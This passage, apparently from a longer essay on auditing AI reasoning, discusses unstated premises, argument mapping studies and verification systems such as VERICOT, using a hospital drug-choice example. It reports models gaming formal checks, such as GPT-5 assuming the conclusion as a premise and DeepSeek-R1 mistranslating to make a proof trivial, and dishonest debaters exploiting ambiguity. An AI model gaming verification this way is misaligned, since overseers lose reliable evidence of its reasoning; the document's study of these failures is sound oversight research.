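Some logicians think the auditor should always add premises until the step is valid. This goes with deductivism, the view that all good arguments are valid, which the philosopher Trudy Govier criticizes in the eCampusOntario chapter on missing premises. Her example is a textbook by Stephen Thomas, who recommends the procedure because it leaves the reader with only one job, deciding whether the premises are true. Govier objects that many good arguments were never meant to be valid. If the auditor adds a false premise only to make such an argument valid, its falsity may not weaken the original argument. So the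 falsity of H1 is no reason to dismiss the trial. Whoever wrote P1 needed only the weaker claim that fewer side effects in a good trial usually mean a safer drug for similar patients.

Thomas also condemns an argument only if every reasonable way of completing it requires a false premise. Govier replies that there are indefinitely many ways to complete an argument, so it is hard to see how a critic could be confident of having ruled them all out.

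In the 1980s, David Hitchcock proposed a more definite answer, that an enthymeme assumes a generalization of its bare conditional over terms that the premises and conclusion share. In "Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal", the shared term is "Socrates", and generalizing over it gives "anything human is mortal". In the hospital's first step, the shared terms are A and B, and the result is H1. This method is attractive because the auditor can test a general claim against other cases, whereas the bare conditional is only about A and B.

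But the writer may never have meant anything so general. Govier discusses Garrett Hardin's argument that, since it would not be shocking to sterilize a woman after her twentieth child, the limit should be lowered until population growth is under control. One could attribute to Hardin the premise that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is permissible in any less extreme case that matters to society. That premise is easy to refute, perhaps easier than the argument itself, so attributing it to him may be unfair. Twardy saw students make the same mistake when they mapped an author's case for cognitive bias. They supplied the premise "people see what they expect", which describes delusion, when the author needed only the claim that people interpret ambiguous evidence in favor of what they already think.

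Gough and Tindale (1985), in *'Hidden' or 'Missing' Premises*, argue that critics should extract premises hidden in the text, not add new ones. One of their examples is the argument that abortion is not murder because the soul doesn't enter the body until the first breath. The hidden premise is that only beings with souls can be murdered, and the argument makes no sense without it. In another example, Bertrand Russell argues that memory won't survive the death of the brain, just as a river won't keep to its course after an earthquake has raised a mountain in its valley. Adding the premise that earthquakes always destroy rivers and never merely redirect them would strengthen the argument, but Gough and Tindale would not let the critic do so, because nothing in the text requires it.

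Govier replies that calling a premise "hidden" doesn't settle which premise it is, since people can disagree about whether the hidden premise is the bare conditional or some generalization of it. Gough and Tindale concede that deciding how many premises are enough is subjective. Their method would also leave the patients out of the hospital argument, because nothing in P1 or S1 hints at them. They could fairly answer that their method is only for establishing what the argument is, and that an objection about the patients belongs to the later stage of deciding whether the argument is any good.

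In 1982 Robert Ennis distinguished the assumptions a person actually used from those the argument needs, which makes this disagreement easier to handle. An overseer who wants to find out how a model arrived at its advice, or whether its reasoning was careless, needs the premise it actually used, and a charitable reconstruction would hide the fault. A board deciding whether the hospital should switch needs the best premise available, whether or not the model used it. Charity is appropriate for this second purpose, provided nobody credits the model with the improved version. Govier makes a similar point about "steelmanning", or answering the strongest version of an opponent's view, where the strengthened argument may no longer be the opponent's.

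### Carroll's regress, and where to stop

If unstated premises are a problem, it is tempting to demand that the model state everything. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that this demand can't be met. In his short dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise accepts two premises:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

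Achilles expects the Tortoise to accept that the two sides are equal to each other, a conclusion that Carroll labels Z. The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not yet that Z follows from them. Achilles therefore asks it to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook. But the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z, because it has not yet accepted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles adds this as premise D, and the same problem recurs. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full.

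Achilles' mistake is to treat a rule of inference as one more premise. To reason from A and B to Z, one has to draw the conclusion, and adding another sentence to the list doesn't do that. Hitchcock applied a related idea to enthymemes in 1998, arguing that in many of them the writer has followed a rule for getting from one kind of claim to another, such as from a trial result to a judgment of safety, and hasn't left out a premise. Whether H1 is a premise or a rule makes little practical difference to an auditor, because either can be bad, and the overseer needs to see it written down.

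Added premises can be useful despite the regress. Let L1 be "if P1 is true, then S1 is true", and let L2 be "if P1 and L1 are true, then S1 is true". L1 could be false, because P1 doesn't guarantee S1, but L2 and every later line in the series would be true whatever the drugs did. The claim that the trial's patients resemble the hospital's differs from all of these lines because it describes patients and someone can check it. An added line continues Achilles' regress if it would be true whatever the facts were.

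Everyday arguments have a second source of endless premises, unrelated to logic. The step from P1 to S1 also assumes that nobody forged the trial data, that the hospital's tablets contain the same drug as the trial's, that the nurses will give the right dose, and so on. Any of these could be false. Govier found the same problem in a short passage by Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield about why it was not obvious in Voltaire's time that fire isn't a substance. She added five premises and was still not sure that the argument was valid, and she calls the outcome of this kind of exercise a monster.

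Teachers of mapping use judgment here. Twardy enforces the rules strictly for the first few weeks, then lets students skip trivial premises but deducts marks for real mistakes that the Rabbit Rule would have caught. Davies and colleagues let a line of reasoning end at a source that people will accept without further argument. They stress that this depends on the context; for example, a housemate's word is enough to establish that there is no milk in the fridge. They treat all these endpoints as provisional. Gough and Tindale would draw out as many premises as a critic needs to begin an adequate critique.

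An auditor can turn this advice into a stopping rule by listing only the assumptions that could realistically be false and would change the decision if they were. The similarity of the patients meets both conditions. That A and B are drugs is not in doubt, and L2 can't be false, so neither belongs on the list. Forged data would change the decision, but forgery is rare enough to leave off the list unless there is some reason to suspect it.

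The rule has limits. Small risks add up, so fifty omitted assumptions, each with a 0.1% chance of being false, could use up the whole 5% of uncertainty that a board might tolerate. The result also depends on who applies the rule. A board member might omit an assumption about kidney function that a pharmacist would consider the main worry. And nobody can apply the rule to an assumption they haven't thought of.

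Twardy estimates that carefully mapping a two-paragraph argument takes half an hour or more, and spent over an hour mapping an argument of Hume's that was already familiar. An explicit natural-language proof should take less time because the model has already separated the premises from the conclusions, but the auditor still has to search for missing premises.

### Whether practice with maps improves reasoning

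Most of the evidence comes from university courses. In the late 1990s, Tim van Gelder and colleagues at the University of Melbourne replaced the usual critical thinking course with one built around mapping exercises on a computer. *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning* (van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming, 2004) reports two studies of students who practiced for twelve weeks. The students took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which has 34 multiple-choice questions, before and after. Their scores rose by about 20%, or 0.87 standard deviations.

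Those studies had no control group, so one has to compare the gains with those in other courses. Hitchcock, in *The Effectiveness of Computer-Assisted Instruction in Critical Thinking*, collected results on the same test, including those from his own course at McMaster University:

| Course | Students | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, argument mapping, 2000 | 50 | 0.88 |
| Melbourne, argument mapping, 2001 | 61 | 0.89 |
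| Melbourne, argument mapping, 2002 | 117 | 0.73 |
| McMaster, lectures and computer exercises | 278 | 0.49 |
| Fullerton, critical thinking courses | 262 | 0.32 |
| Monash, half philosophy and half traditional critical thinking | 174 | 0.28 |
| Melbourne, philosophy of science | 42 | 0.33 |
| Monash, introductory philosophy | 61 | 0.29 |
| Fullerton, introductory philosophy | 90 | 0.14 |

The mapping classes improved most, but they also differed from the others in their teachers, students and amount of homework. Twardy, a skeptic from Monash, suspected that van Gelder's enthusiasm explained much of the result and took over the teaching to find out. Twardy was new to the material and thought the first half of the course went badly. The class still gained about 0.72 standard deviations, so van Gelder's presence can't account for most of the effect.

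Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 before-and-after studies, many of them unpublished, of one-semester courses and found an average gain of about 0.7. The average was 0.85 in the fifteen courses that used mapping most intensively. Other reviews estimated a gain of about 0.11 from a semester at college and 0.34 from critical thinking courses in general. At the time, nobody had run a large randomized trial.

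It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the maps. When other researchers tried the Melbourne method and got weaker results, van Gelder (2006), in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, replied that they had left out a crucial ingredient, and named practice as the most important one. This reasonably defends the course but weakens the case for the diagrams, since students could also practice intensively on prose arguments. Twardy suspected that a traditional course with as much practice would not do as well, but admitted that this could be wrong.

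*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) reports a study with a proper, though not randomized, control group. Over several years, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a twelve-week seminar in which they mapped passages from philosophy papers for at least ten hours a week, including homework. The control group was 56 students at the same university, many of whom had wanted to take the seminar but could not get a place. Everyone took a logical reasoning section from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. Seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and control students by 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). A grader who did not know which students had taken the seminar also gave higher marks to the seminar students' essays, but this comparison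 included only 15 of them.

Cullen and colleagues cite earlier mapping studies in which students took both tests and gained only a third as much on the LSAT as on the California test. They consider the California test unreliable, so the large gains in the older studies may be partly due to the test. The Princeton result is therefore the stronger evidence. Boggess and Bendit-Shtull, in *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study*, reanalyzed the Princeton data with methods that adjust for differences between the two groups, and also concluded that the seminar had raised LSAT scores. Such adjustments cannot separate the effect of the maps from that of the small classes and weekly feedback, because the control students had no training in argument analysis.

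Hoffmann and Catrambone's results are less encouraging. They asked 95 students to write arguments for two given conclusions. Roughly two thirds had learned to use mapping software and used it here, while the rest came from another course, had no systematic training in argument and typed in a word processor. The mappers did no better on one conclusion, and users of one of the two mapping programs did slightly worse on the other. Across all three groups, the students gave no reason for 28% of the parts of their conclusions, and insufficient reasons for 35% of the remainder. These results don't refute the earlier findings, because the students were not assigned to groups at random and their training was far lighter than Princeton's, but they suggest that an overseer shouldn't expect much from the software without the months of practice. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies of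 argument visualization, still found few large controlled experiments.

None of these studies reports a separate score for finding unstated premises. Some LSAT questions ask which assumption an argument depends on, but Cullen and colleagues give only total scores. Van Gelder thinks it plausible that mapping improves some skills, such as verbal reasoning and argument analysis, more than others, but leaves the question to closer analysis of the data. The closest evidence comes from the classroom. Cullen and colleagues list omitting important assumptions among the common errors in their students' maps, and Twardy's students kept leaving out the most important premise.

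## Software that extracts premises and tests each step

People leave out premises even when their task is to explain an answer in full. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, took 100 explanations from each of three datasets used to train and test models. WorldTree and QASC explain the answers to school science questions, and e-SNLI explains why one everyday sentence follows from another. Two annotators translated the explanations into logic and classified 58% of them as invalid. Of all the explanations, 26% would have been valid with one reasonable extra premise, 11% contained a logical error, such as confusing "some" with "all", and 20% contained no argument that the annotators could identify. The annotators agreed on only 72% of the explanations they both examined, so these percentages are rough.

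One WorldTree explanation concludes that changes in the environment don't affect a bean plant's type of seed. Its premises include that seed type is inherited, that inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and that the environment affects acquired characteristics. The conclusion follows only if the environment affects *nothing but* acquired characteristics, and if anything affected by a change in the environment is also affected by the environment. Hardly anyone would think to write down the second of these premises, but a program that tested only the stated lines would reject the explanation without it. Software that audits everyday arguments therefore has to supply missing premises as well as test steps.

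### How VERICOT checks a chain of thought

VERICOT, a system by Feng and colleagues, extracts premises and tests each step. It uses a language model for all reading and writing of English, and a solver for the logic. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. A conclusion follows from the premises if they can't all be true while the conclusion is false.

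Their worked example concerns Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob. The question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023, and the source document grants it to children under 21 who live with a parent. A model reasons as follows:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with Bob, a parent.
2. In 2023, Charlie is at most 18.
3. Anyone aged 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies.
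4. So Charlie qualifies.

VERICOT takes each line through the same procedure:

- **Translation.** The language model turns the line into a formula. Line 2 becomes age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. If the vocabulary has no term for age yet, the model adds one and tries again, up to three times.
- **Contradiction.** The solver checks whether the formula conflicts with anything already on the list.
- **Entailment.** The solver checks whether the formula follows from the list. If it does, VERICOT adds it and moves on.
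- **Premise generation.** If the line neither conflicts nor follows, the language model proposes premises from the question, the document or common sense. VERICOT translates these too, discards any that conflict with the list, and tests the line again. A line that still doesn't follow counts as "ungrounded".
- **Judgment.** A language model can then judge whether each premise from the document really has a source there, and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable. This stage is optional.

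Line 1 comes from the question. Line 2 doesn't follow from line 1 because nothing on the list connects ages with birth years, so the model adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is never more than the current year minus the year of birth. Line 3 follows from the document's more generous rule about people under 21, and line 4 follows from the lines before it. The overseer receives the four lines and the three premises they depend on, each labeled with its source.

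The example also shows how literally a solver applies premises. Feng and colleagues write that VERICOT would have found a contradiction if line 2 had wrongly put Charlie's age at 15 or less. But the premise about birth years sets only an upper limit of 18, so a 12-year-old Charlie would satisfy both the premise and the wrong line. With that premise alone, the line would be ungrounded, not contradictory. A contradiction would require another premise that sets a lower limit on his age.

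### What passed and what failed

Feng and colleagues tested VERICOT on chains of thought that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for problems from three sources. ProofWriter consists of artificial puzzles with rules such as "if something is big then it visits the rabbit". BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has questions about American tax law. A chain passes if every line passes. They measure precision as the share of passing chains that reached the right final answer. The fourth column shows the share of failing chains that reached the right answer, calculated from their other figures.

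| Test set | Chains that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among those that failed | Passed without generated premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 3.3% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 2.9% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 0.6% |

Nearly all the passes depended on generated premises. Without them, only about two of the 367 SARA chains passed, and one of those had the wrong answer. Precision in this version was 100% on ProofWriter, 57.1% on BioASQ and 50.0% on SARA, but so few chains passed that these figures mean little.

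With generated premises, a pass on ProofWriter is a good sign that the answer is right. On BioASQ, a pass is very weak evidence, because chains that failed were right almost as often. Only about 86 BioASQ chains passed, so the four-point gap could easily be chance. The difference between the datasets makes sense, since a puzzle contains every relevant fact and a medical question doesn't. Precision measures only whether the final answer is right, and a chain can reach a right answer from a false premise.

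A model judge also assessed the premises. It found a source for 87% to 96% of those attributed to a document, depending on the test set, and accepted 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones. It judged 77% to 81% of the common-sense premises necessary for their step, so roughly a fifth gave an overseer more to read without helping the argument. No person made these judgments, so the percentages reflect any systematic errors the judge makes.

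### What a pass or a failure means

A pass means that the translated conclusion follows if the translated premises hold. Feng and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee that the premises are true or that the translation is accurate. Suppose another page of the benefit rules excludes anyone who works full time, and Charlie works full time. If the model never extracts that rule, the chain still passes.

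The check for contradictions has the same limit. In one ProofWriter puzzle, a chain correctly concluded that the mouse visits the rabbit, but one line said that the only eating in the puzzle was the mouse eating the tiger. This was false, because the puzzle also states that the rabbit eats the dog. VERICOT classified the line as ungrounded rather than as a contradiction because its list didn't include the fact that the rabbit eats the dog.

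Ungrounded lines were the most common cause of failure, and many failures expose bad reasoning. One BioASQ chain included the claim that certain channels in cell membranes could carry very large drug molecules, although it had already given the channels' limit as 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular weight). VERICOT found the contradiction using a generated premise that all such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons. The verdict therefore depends on that premise, which a chemist could check but most hospital board members could not.

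Other failures come from the limits of the logic. A tax chain about a farm worker included the remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications". VERICOT's logic cannot express that something might be true, so the whole chain failed. When Feng and colleagues gave the model this feedback, it deleted the remark as unnecessary, and the revised chain passed. The deletion was harmless here, but in the hospital's case the deleted line could be "B might be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys", the line the board most needs to read.

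Overall, revision improved the pass rate more than it improved accuracy. After one round of feedback from the solver, the share of chains that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 33.4% on BioASQ and from 15.2% to 25.2% on SARA. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rose by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 points on SARA. The revised chains may well be easier to audit, but a higher pass rate is poor evidence that a model is reasoning better.

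### Other ways to divide the work

VERICOT looks for premises after the model has reached its conclusion. Abdaljalil and colleagues reverse the order in *Audit-of-Understanding*, where the model lists and audits its premises before it starts on the answer. This order should make the model less likely to invent premises to suit its conclusion, because it has not reached one yet.

They also prove that if the audit never makes a mistake, no unsupported premise can affect the answer. The proof assumes that the answer depends only on the question and the approved premises. Prompting a language model can't guarantee this, because the model may use an assumption that it never listed. For an imperfect audit, they bound the added risk of error by summing two kinds of mistake over all the premises: approving an unsupported one that the answer then uses, and rejecting a good one that the answer needed.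 If four unsupported premises would each affect the answer and the audit wrongly approves 5% of such premises, the first kind alone can raise the risk by as much as 20 percentage points. Their experiments used only small models.

Mukherjee and colleagues use a language model instead of a solver. The model links each step to the earlier steps it depends on, then checks it against those alone. On GSM8K's word problems, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying steps from 68.5% to 79.8%. The largest gain was on steps that are correct in themselves but rest on an earlier mistake. In solutions with a wrong final answer, GPT-4o recognized 13% of these steps when it was given everything that came before and 45% when it was given only the linked premises. Another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, supplied the reference labels, and two of the researchers checked about a tenth of them.

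Such links would help an overseer find the affected steps if P1 turned out to be false. But they can't reveal the gap about the hospital's patients, which no earlier step mentions.

Software can also repair the argument. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes Explanation-Refiner, in which a language model translates an explanation into formulas and a theorem prover tries to derive the conclusion from them. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and rewrites the explanation, up to ten times. With GPT-4, the share of valid explanations rose from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, from 12% to 55% on QASC and from 2% to 37% on WorldTree, whose explanations can run to sixteen sentences.

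A successor by the same group produces more valid explanations, mainly because it gives the model more precise feedback and corrects more of its malformed formulas. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems using the same model, DeepSeek-V3. The successor raised the final share of valid explanations from 69% to 95% on e-SNLI, from 38% to 90% on QASC and from 31% to 73% on WorldTree.

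### Errors in translation

A prover can't check whether a formula means the same as the sentence it came from. It will reject a formula with a misplaced variable, but it will accept one with a wrong "all" or "some", or a reversed "if", because these errors change the meaning and leave the formula well formed. For example, a prover accepts "all animals are mammals" as readily as "all dogs are mammals".

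In their 2025 paper, Quan and colleagues counted such errors by hand in samples of 100 translated explanations. The rate of errors with "all" and "some" ranged from 3% to 38%, depending on the model, the dataset and the version of the system. Pass rates cannot be used to detect these errors. When the team removed the stage in which a model double-checks these words, the errors became more common, but the number of explanations that passed hardly changed, and with DeepSeek-V3 it rose slightly on two of the three datasets.

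A mistranslation can also hide a missing premise. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate the premises into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and decide whether a conclusion followed. One problem has a premise about winning at a place and a conclusion about winning at an event, so it needs a linking premise that whoever wins at the place where an event is held wins at that event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the first premise as though it were already about the event, and wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The proof then passed Lean's check without the linking premise, so the check could not reveal that it was missing. In another problem, the same model translated a design *by* Max as a design that Max *adores*, and a model used as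 a judge did not notice.

*SymDiag* (2026) describes a system that, as a precaution, translates each step into symbols twice and flags any incompatible versions. This should catch careless slips, but not a misreading that both versions share, such as using one symbol for both senses of "safer". When a step doesn't follow, the system can also produce a counterexample, a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. This only partly automates the advice to suppose that P1 is true and S1 false, because the counterexample can contain only what is in the translation, and so would not include elderly patients with weak kidneys.

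### Premises made to order

The main objection to generating premises is that a model prompted to make a step follow will produce a premise that does so, even if the premise is false or no one ever meant it. In the hospital argument, S1 doesn't follow from P1, so VERICOT would prompt the model for a premise. The model might well generate H1, that the drug with fewer side effects in a trial is safer, and label it common sense. Nothing on the list conflicts with H1, so the step would pass unless the judge rejected H1.

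H1 would also hide the premise that matters, which is that the trial's patients resemble the hospital's. Once H1 is on the list, S1 follows for any patients, so the program would not need that premise to complete the step. If the model did add it, a judge could correctly mark it as unnecessary, since the step is valid without it.

People who checked Explanation-Refiner's repaired explanations found no false sentences on e-SNLI or WorldTree, and on QASC they found them in about 2% of explanations. Most of those were overgeneralizations, such as that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false of snakes. Few explanations merely repeated the premise and conclusion, though this was more common on WorldTree. These results offer limited reassurance, because Quan and colleagues built every science example from the *correct* answer to its question, so true premises were available. An overseer is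 most worried about arguments for wrong answers, which models can also supply, as Entailer's proof that rabbits have six legs shows.

Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, come closer to testing the objection. They gave a language model the premise and claim of an everyday argument and asked it for one to three statements leading from the premise to the claim. They also asked for a second chain from the same premise to a conclusion that contradicted the claim or was unrelated to it. In one of their datasets, the premise is that Jane taught piano and the claim is that Jane spent the morning with coffee and a book. The dataset supplies the missing premise that none of Jane's students had a lesson that day. This connects the premise to the claim, but nothing in the original premise makes it more likely than a day full of lessons.

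They then used a solver to test whether the claim followed. These are the shares of 250 arguments from each dataset in which it did:

| Added premises | Short stories, such as Jane's | Arguments from online debate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| Generated, one statement | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Generated, three statements | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The generated premises did better on the test than the datasets' own, but the test measures only whether an added premise connects the original one to the claim, as the prompt asked, and not whether it is true. The test is also lenient. About half the stories passed with no added premise, partly because the program treats two phrases as equivalent if a model rates their meanings as similar enough. For example, it counts "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" as the same, although a moving tiger may be swimming.

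Kim and colleagues found fewer deliberate-seeming shortcuts than the objection might suggest. When a model translated and proved in a single pass, it usually reported that it could not decide or had failed instead of forcing a proof, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. But when they split the work into two stages and told the second to prove the conclusion from a fixed translation, GPT-5 added premises of its own in 107 of 909 runs. In the 105 cases they classified, GPT-5 assumed the conclusion in 59, added general knowledge in 17, and added something with no basis in 13. It tended to add premises after an earlier attempt at the proof had failed.

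A program can catch the crudest of these by comparing the premises before and after the proof, which was enough to find all of GPT-5's additions. *LogicTrack*, by Hu and colleagues, lowers a step's score if any of its premises comes from the question being decided, and the model has to redo any step that scores too low. That would prevent the conclusion itself from being used as a premise, but probably not H1, a general claim about drugs. Whether H1 counts as acceptable common sense is again up to a model.

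Defenders of these systems can reply that the premise is now visible, so the overseer can reject it. The leap from P1 to S1 was easy to miss until VERICOT stated it as a claim about all drugs and all trials, which a pharmacist can dispute. GPT-5's additions also support this reply, since anyone who sees the conclusion among the premises will know to reject it.

The reply holds when the overseer reads the premise in plain words, knows enough to judge it, and can withhold approval from the step. A board member may well accept a false claim about molecular weights, particularly if it is marked "common sense" in a long list where a fifth of the entries are unnecessary. Reading the list doesn't help if the error is in the translation from sentences to formulas. For example, the overseer may approve a sentence about a design by Max while the solver uses a formula about designs that Max adores.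 Someone has to compare the sentences with the formulas, or at least with a translation of the formulas back into English.

An overseer who rejects H1 still has to weigh the trial, and VERICOT helps little with that. The more modest premise, that the trial's patients resemble the hospital's, wouldn't make the step valid, so VERICOT would still classify S1 as ungrounded. A system built on strict entailment therefore favors sweeping premises over careful ones, and training can strengthen this bias. When Feng and colleagues trained a small model to prefer chains that passed verification to chains that failed, its pass rate rose by about four points on both BioASQ and ProofWriter, while its accuracy changed by less than one point. In the hospital's case, such training would reward a chain that asserts H1 over one that compares the patients and concludes that B is *probably* safer.

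## Vague and equivocal premises in steps that look valid

H1 is easy to dispute because it makes one definite claim. S1, the claim that B is safer than A, is less definite because it depends on what "safer" means. An auditor who checks one line at a time may read the word in whichever sense suits that line. A team at OpenAI repeatedly ran into this problem in 2019, when it staged debates in which two people defended different answers to a physics question and a non-expert judge had to pick the right one. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the general form of the problem.

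### How both checks can pass

Suppose someone argues for Y from two premises: that X is true, and that X implies Y. X is ambiguous between two claims:

- X1 is true but does not imply Y.
- X2 implies Y but is false.

An auditor may read an ambiguous claim X as X1 when checking whether it is true, and as X2 when checking whether it implies Y. Both checks pass, although neither reading gives a sound argument. If an opponent attacks either premise, the arguer can choose the reading of X that makes that premise true. Barnes and Christiano compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

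In the hospital argument, S1 plays the part of X and C the part of Y. If B causes fewer rashes than A but occasionally destroys a liver, as in the earlier example, the fault turns up in a different place depending on how one reads "safer":

| "Safer" in S1 | "Safer" in P3 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer side effects | Fewer side effects | P3 is unacceptable, because it ignores the livers |
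| Less overall risk | Less overall risk | S1 does not follow from P1 |
| Fewer side effects | Less overall risk | S1 and P3 are both fine, but C does not follow from them |

Two auditors could therefore disagree about whether the argument has a bad premise or a bad step, and each could be right on their own reading. A third auditor who read each line in its most favorable sense would find nothing wrong.

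### The iceberg and the primes

One physics problem concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in its displacement would raise the water. But its displacement doesn't increase, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more of the ice is now under water. But the water level doesn't change, because the extra ice below the surface only takes up room that the bubble took up before. The debater could use the second meaning to defend the claim about displacement and the first to defend the claim about spilling.

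An opponent can explain the shift to the judge, but Barnes and Christiano found that this did not work reliably when each side had only a few lines. They also expected the problem to be much worse with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

Their other example is simpler. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a dishonest debater claims there are five, arguing that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. Both counts are right if "between" includes the endpoints, but then adding them counts 5 twice. If the upper range excludes 5, the ranges no longer overlap, but the upper one contains only one prime, 7. An auditor looking for suspicious terms would probably examine "prime" and overlook "between".

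### Vague terms and where to draw the line

"Iceberg" and "between" each have distinct meanings here, so it makes sense to ask which one the debater intended. A vague term can have a single meaning and still cause the same trouble. Suppose a health service is considering a drug:

- V1: 12% of patients improve on the drug.
- V2: So the drug helps a substantial share of patients.
- V3: The service should fund any drug that helps a substantial share of patients.
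- V4: So the service should fund the drug.

V2 and V3 use "substantial" in the same sense, "large enough to matter". But V2 holds only if the threshold for "substantial" is 12% or lower. If V3 is acceptable only when the threshold is 40% or higher, because the service can't afford every drug that does nothing for most patients, then no single threshold makes both premises acceptable.

If 45% of patients had improved, any cutoff from 40% to 45% would have worked, and the argument would have been fine without anyone specifying one. So a vague word is not a fault in itself. The auditor should ask which cutoffs would make each premise true, then check whether any cutoff works for all of them.

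Vagueness can also build up over many steps, as in the sorites paradox. If ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap after 9,999 removals. The same reasoning could mislead the health service. It might accept that a drug that helps 40% of patients is worth funding, and that a drop of a tenth of a percentage point never stops a drug from being worth funding. After 280 such steps it should fund the drug that helps 12%, and after 400 it should fund one that helps nobody.

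Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. Some think there is a sharp line somewhere and nobody knows where. If so, exactly one of the 400 steps crosses it, and each step has on average a 0.25% chance of being the bad one. Edgington has argued that vagueness behaves in much the same way even without a hidden line, because each step falls very slightly short of certain and the shortfalls add up. On either view, an auditor could pass every step with 99.75% confidence and still have no reason to accept the conclusion. Comparing lines that are far apart helps, because nobody who reads the first and last lines of the drug argument together will accept it.

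### Definitions and substitution

The obvious remedy is to make the model define its key terms before it starts. This doesn't remove the fault, but it turns it into an ordinary bad step or bad premise. If "safer" is defined as "carries less overall risk", the board can see that P1 gives only the number of side effects. If "substantial" is defined as "at least 10%", the health service can see that V3 would commit it to far more drugs than it wants.

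For example, *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a collection of false health claims that cite real studies, includes the claim that COVID-19 vaccines inhibit the repair of damaged DNA. The cited study concerned the virus's spike protein, and the claim applied the finding to the spike protein involved in vaccination. Giving the two proteins different names shows that the argument needs another premise, that they behave alike, which a biologist can check.

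Definitions fail when nobody notices that they are incomplete. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot deliberately spoiled definitions. No model caught the fault in 69 of them, and 62 of those had structural faults, such as a missing qualifier. For example, a definition of "conversation" omitted the words "between the user and the system", so it also covered exchanges between two systems. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a spoiled definition that at least one simpler model rejected. The paper attributes this to models with more background knowledge filling in the missing words themselves. A pharmacist reading a loose definition of "safer" might well do the same.

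Readers also forget definitions. A model could define "safer" as "causes fewer side effects" on the first page of a proof and state P3 on the tenth, where most people would take the word in its everyday sense and agree with P3.

The substitution test guards against this. The auditor replaces the term with its definition everywhere it occurs, then rechecks the truth of each premise and the support for each conclusion. With "causes fewer side effects", the relevant lines become:

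- S1: So B causes fewer side effects than A.
- P3: A hospital should use whichever of two drugs causes fewer side effects when it costs no more.

The steps are now valid, at least for patients like those in the trial, but no doctor would agree to P3. With "carries less overall risk", P3 becomes reasonable, but S1 no longer follows from P1. To catch both problems, an auditor would need to recheck both the steps and whether P3 is acceptable.

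The test can still fail, for example if the auditor picks the wrong word. Trying every combination of readings is impractical, since an argument with ten words that each have two senses has 1,024 of them. A sensible place to start is with words that connect one step to the next, such as "safer". A word that changes meaning between unrelated premises is usually harmless, because the argument doesn't rely on it having the same meaning in both.

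The definition may also contain an ambiguous term, such as "side effects". If the original term is vague, the auditor has to replace it with a numerical cutoff and show that every possible cutoff fails, because the writer can reply that any single number was the wrong one.

### Translation into logic

Software that translates sentences into formulas can expose an equivocation if it gives each sense its own symbol. Suppose it writes S1 as fewer_side_effects(B, A) and uses less_risk in P3. A solver will then report that C does not follow, and the software has to supply a premise that connects the two, such as "drugs with fewer side effects carry less risk." That premise is close to H1, and a pharmacist would reject it.

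But if the software writes safer(B, A) in both places, the argument passes, and the overseer may trust it more than before. VERICOT's design makes this more likely because the model adds a new term only when its existing vocabulary can't express a line. Once "safer" has a symbol, the model has little reason to create another. The opposite mistake, using two symbols for one sense, makes a good argument appear to have a gap.

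Logic can help with vagueness. Let t be the threshold for "substantial", as a percentage. V2 requires t ≤ 12, and V3 is acceptable only if t ≥ 40, so a solver can quickly show that no value of t satisfies both. But someone still has to choose the 40, which everyone could avoid doing while "substantial" was left vague.

### Cross-examination

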